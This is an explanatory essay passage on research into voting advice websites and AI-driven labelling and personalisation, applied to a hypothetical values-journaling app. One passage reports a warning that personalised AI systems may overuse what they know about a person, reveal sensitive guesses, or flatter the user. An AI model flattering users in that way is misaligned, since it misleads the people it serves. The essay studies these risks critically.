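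Voting advice websites have used fixed lists of statements to record people's opinions for decades. A typical site asks whether the user agrees with about 30 statements, such as "Gay couples should be allowed to adopt children", and ranks the parties by how well their positions match the user's answers. The original printed version of the Dutch Stemwijzer reached 500 people, but more than half of voters used a voting advice tool before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

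*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) tested how much the choice of statements affects the advice voters get. Belgian political scientists had written 50 statements for a real website and tried to balance the topics and avoid favouring the left or the right. A random sample of 1,000 Belgians answered all 50, but the website needed only 36. There are about 938 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, so the researchers used a computer to calculate each person's best match for 500,000 random selections.

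| Party or alliance | Lowest share of first places | Average | Highest | Vote in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats | 5% | 16% | 32% | 30% |
| Liberals | 0.3% | 7% | 23% | 19% |
| Far right | 4% | 12.5% | 26% | 19% |

The people and their answers stayed the same, and only the list changed. Extreme results were rare, since about 95% of the lists would have given the Christian democrats between 8% and 24% of the recommendations. But two honest teams could easily have built websites where one recommended the same party twice as often as the other. Giving more weight to the issues each party emphasised made the results vary more.

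The balanced pool of statements also favoured the socialists, matching an average of 39% of people with them when they had won 16% of the vote. This doesn't prove that the list was wrong, because people also vote out of habit, for leaders, or to keep someone else out. *A perfect match?* (2014) judges a Belgian site by whether it matches people with parties close to them on a left–right scale, and finds that the results resemble that model. But the left–right scale is itself a simple taxonomy of politics, so agreement with it is better evidence that the site is consistent than that its matches are correct.

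Real voting advice websites can also give the same person different advice. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison of two Dutch sites before the 2006 election, in which only 43% of people who used both got the same advice. One site recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of a sample, and the other to 12%.

The heading above a statement seems to matter less than whether the statement is worded negatively. Researchers varied the headings above Dutch policy statements, placing one about niqabs, for example, under either "immigration" or "integration". The heading affected answers to only about one statement in eight, while negative wording, such as "forbidden" instead of "allowed", affected about one in three. This is mildly reassuring about category names, but participants were giving opinions on public policy, not describing themselves.

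The designers of a journaling app could run a similar simulation by removing a few values from the list at random, labelling the same year of entries again and checking how often the top value changes. If our journal writer's top value came out as "caring" with one list and "tradition" with another that was just as sensible, the app should not tell her that either one is what matters most to her. Voters can look up what a party has promised, but she has no published record to check whether her Sunday dinners are a matter of caring or tradition.

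### Do people follow the advice?

Early studies suggested that voting advice had large effects. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, by Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, combined 55 results from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It reports the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between users and non-users.

| Outcome | All studies | Randomised experiments only |
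|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing one's choice of party | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 70% of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that 81% of users do, while 1.24 means 74%. Most of the apparent effect on turnout therefore disappears when researchers randomly assign the tool or an invitation to use it. The obvious explanation is that people who look for voting advice are already more interested in politics. Only five experimental results were available for each outcome, and the ranges in brackets include modest effects.

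The same problem would affect any comparison between people who use a journaling app and people who don't, because someone who downloads an app about her values is presumably already thinking about them.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Quality Not Quantity*, Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025) surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France around the 2024 European elections and invited half of them to use a voting advice site. The invitation also had no detectable effect on the usual outcomes of whether people voted, whether they changed their minds about a party, and what they knew about politics. Only about 40% of those invited used the site, but the researchers still found no effect after adjusting for this.

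### An effect that the usual measure missed

Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues argue in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that counting how many people switch parties is the wrong way to test whether voting advice has an effect. Advice can persuade some people to leave their party and others to stay. Suppose that, out of 100 people, it makes five switch who would have stayed and five stay who would have switched. The number of switchers is unchanged, even though the advice changed ten people's choices.

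They tested this with 3,350 British adults shortly before the 2024 general election. Half used a site that asked for their views on 25 issues and then ranked the parties. The other half answered the same questions but saw no ranking. The researchers could work out from their answers which party the site would have put first, and so compare people who saw a recommendation with similar people who did not.

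| Effect of seeing a party ranked first | Immediately | After 3 days | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the party seems on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share who intend to vote for it, or did | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points, which could be chance |

About a third of the effect on people's party preferences remained after roughly two weeks. The researchers found no effect in the same data when they used the older method of counting switchers.

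Among people who had not made up their minds, seeing a party ranked first raised its share of actual votes by 6.7 percentage points. It had practically no effect on people who had already decided. This fits the choice blindness experiments, in which people more often accepted false answers about opinions they held with little confidence.

This is the closest large experiment to the trial that journaling apps need. Both groups had to think about the same questions, so the difference comes from seeing the result. A trial of value labels could copy this design by labelling everyone's entries but showing the labels to only half of the writers. The main question would be whether each writer moves towards their own labels, since an average can hide changes in opposite directions.

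The effects should be weaker for AI labels on personal reflections. A voting site gives people facts they may not have known, such as which party agrees with them about taxes, and many people are glad to act on that information. On the other hand, the British participants saw the advice only once, not every day.

### Better informed, or just first on the list?

Frese and colleagues also looked for an effect of the advice itself by examining cases where two parties were almost tied for first place. In these cases, a one-point difference in agreement, such as 71% instead of 70%, determines which party the site ranks first, though it should make no real difference to how well a party suits someone. The party ranked first was 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to get the person's vote.

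The researchers conclude that the advice helps people make better-informed choices, since more of them vote for the party closest to their views. There is reason to doubt this, because their method relies on near ties, where the two parties suit the voter about equally well. The extra votes must therefore come largely from the ranking, and as Walgrave and colleagues showed, a different set of statements could have put the other party first.

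The same kind of near tie can occur in an app that names someone's "top value". If a month of entries contains eleven labels for caring and ten for independence, the screen may still show caring first in large type. The app could instead show the two as roughly equal, or display a note that a single entry would change the order.

The Swiss website smartvote recommends individual candidates, and this seems to have led more voters to choose candidates one by one. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) compares results across cantons, where smartvote became available at different times. It finds that more voters split their ballots between parties, but turnout did not change and no party clearly gained. A tool can apparently change how people decide without pushing them all in one direction.

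### Advice from chatbots

Some voters now ask chatbots for voting advice, and can describe what they care about in their own words instead of responding to a fixed list of statements. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots with invented voter profiles. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The authority warned people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice.

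The test measured the quality of the advice, not its effect on voters, and newer models may do better. It still shows that removing the list doesn't remove the bias. Anyone can read the 36 statements on a voting site and complain about them, as parties often do. A chatbot may also favour some answers, but it has no list to inspect. Nor would a journaling app that described each entry in free text, without fixed categories.

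### When people see the categories assigned to them

Platforms also sort their users into categories for advertising. In a 2018 survey published in January 2019, the Pew Research Center asked 963 American adults with Facebook accounts to look at the page where Facebook listed their supposed interests and traits. Of these, 74% had not known that the list existed. The categories reflected their real interests according to 59%, while 27% said they were not very accurate or not accurate at all. About half were uncomfortable that Facebook had made the list. Of those Facebook had given a political label, 73% found it accurate.

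People can evidently think a label is accurate and still dislike it. More than a quarter rejected their labels, even though the list came from their own behaviour. Pew did not ask whether anyone saw themselves differently afterwards. The agreement figures are also weak evidence that the labels were specific to each person, because many people would accept a stranger's list if it contained "music", "travel" and "food".

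Most users didn't know about the categories, so any influence before they learned of them must have come from the adverts and posts they saw. An advert or post can imply a social label, but only to someone who wonders why she is seeing it. A journaling app shows users its labels, which makes them easier to dispute but also harder to ignore.

Newer tools let people edit what a system has inferred about them. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a page that lists the topics it has inferred a user likes and lets her ask for more or less of each. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) describes a research tool for the social network Bluesky that goes further. The tool groups posts a user has liked, suggests what each group has in common, and lets her split or merge the groups. She then moves a cursor on a map to blend the groups into a feed.

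Tasteply has an unusual kind of residual category. It takes whatever the groups fail to explain about a person's likes and treats this as her general taste, with a slider for how much it counts. The score for a post is its similarity to the chosen groups, multiplied by its similarity to the general taste raised to a power that the slider sets. Here are two invented posts:

| | Similarity to chosen groups | Similarity to general taste | Score with slider at 0 | Score with slider at 1 |
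|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

With the slider at 0, only the named groups affect the ranking, and post A comes first. At 1, post B comes first because of the part of her taste that has no name. A journaling app could similarly let entries that fit none of its values influence the next prompt instead of discarding them.

Only five people, all researchers in the field, tried Tasteply, for 15 minutes each. One regrouped her interests several times until the groups matched how she used social media. Another recalled that a niche interest she had looked at briefly kept coming back in unrelated sessions. A third suggested that a like should update only the groups in use at the time. In a journal, an anxious week at work would then affect prompts about work but not those about family.

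Editing protects people only partly, because they can't pick a category that isn't on the list. They may also not bother to edit, since someone who opens an app to write about a bad day probably doesn't want to update the app's model of her first.

### How much evidence a label needs

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI systems that combine information about a person from social media, chatbots and a calendar. Its software built 200 profiles from more than a million anonymised records of social media activity. It also sorts people into twelve fixed types of "hidden persona", which are meant to explain their preferences.

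The software requires repeated evidence before it adds a preference to a profile. An explicit action such as a like counts for one point, and an implicit one such as lingering over a post counts for half. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, which means lingering about 100 times. A short-term interest needs only three points. The researchers chose these thresholds by trying them out on their own data, so they can't be assumed to suit other systems. But requiring repeated evidence would help a journaling app, where one vivid sentence about a promotion can outweigh everything else written in a quiet month.

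But repetition cannot show that the explanation is right. Someone may read about marathons every day because she wants to achieve something, because her sister runs or because she is recovering from an injury. Each profile also combines the records of about ten real users to protect their privacy, so no actual person could confirm the motive. In a journaling app, the writer can confirm it if the app prompts her to.

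Jiang and colleagues also warn that systems with more knowledge about a person may overuse it. They may keep mentioning the same interest, bring it into unrelated requests, reveal sensitive guesses or flatter the user. A journaling app that connected every entry to family would have the first two faults, even if family did matter to the writer.

### One sentence about identity

A label that the user never sees can also change what a system recommends. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) gave three language models a list of 25 films or songs that a real person had liked and asked for recommendations. The study then repeated the request with the same list and one extra sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female."

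Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question, so the researchers also tried three rewordings with no information about identity. They scored the difference between two lists of recommendations from 0, for identical lists, to 1. Rewording alone produced differences of 0.45 to 0.61, depending on the model and the data. The sentence about gender, age or both produced differences of 0.52 to 0.64. These were larger than the differences from rewording for every model, with both films and songs, but only by 0.03 to 0.08.

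The direction of the change is more informative than its size. With the extra sentence, the lists moved towards items that were more popular with the person's gender or age group than with users in general. The models had the person's own choices but still gave some weight to what others in that group tend to choose. Gan and Dong removed about 62% of this shift by moving such items down the list. The group's favourites were evidently not essential for pleasing the individual, since the share of lists with at least one item that the person went on to like rose from 84% to 88% after this adjustment, although another measure of ranking quality fell slightly.

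Nobody saw these recommendations, so the experiment shows only a change in the system, not in people. It also tested gender and age rather than values. But a journaling app may well include a summary such as "main value: caring" in the request that generates tomorrow's journaling prompt. The model could then suggest what it expects caring people to want, even if this month's entries are mostly about being tired of looking after others. The app's developers could use the same method to test for this, adding and removing the summary while keeping the entries fixed and including some rewordings for comparison.

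Because rewording has a large effect, a developer who rephrases an instruction can change our writer's suggestions from one week to the next, and she may think the app has noticed something new about her. Sending the model her entries without a profile would remove the explicit label but not every cue, because a model can often infer a person's age or gender from their writing.
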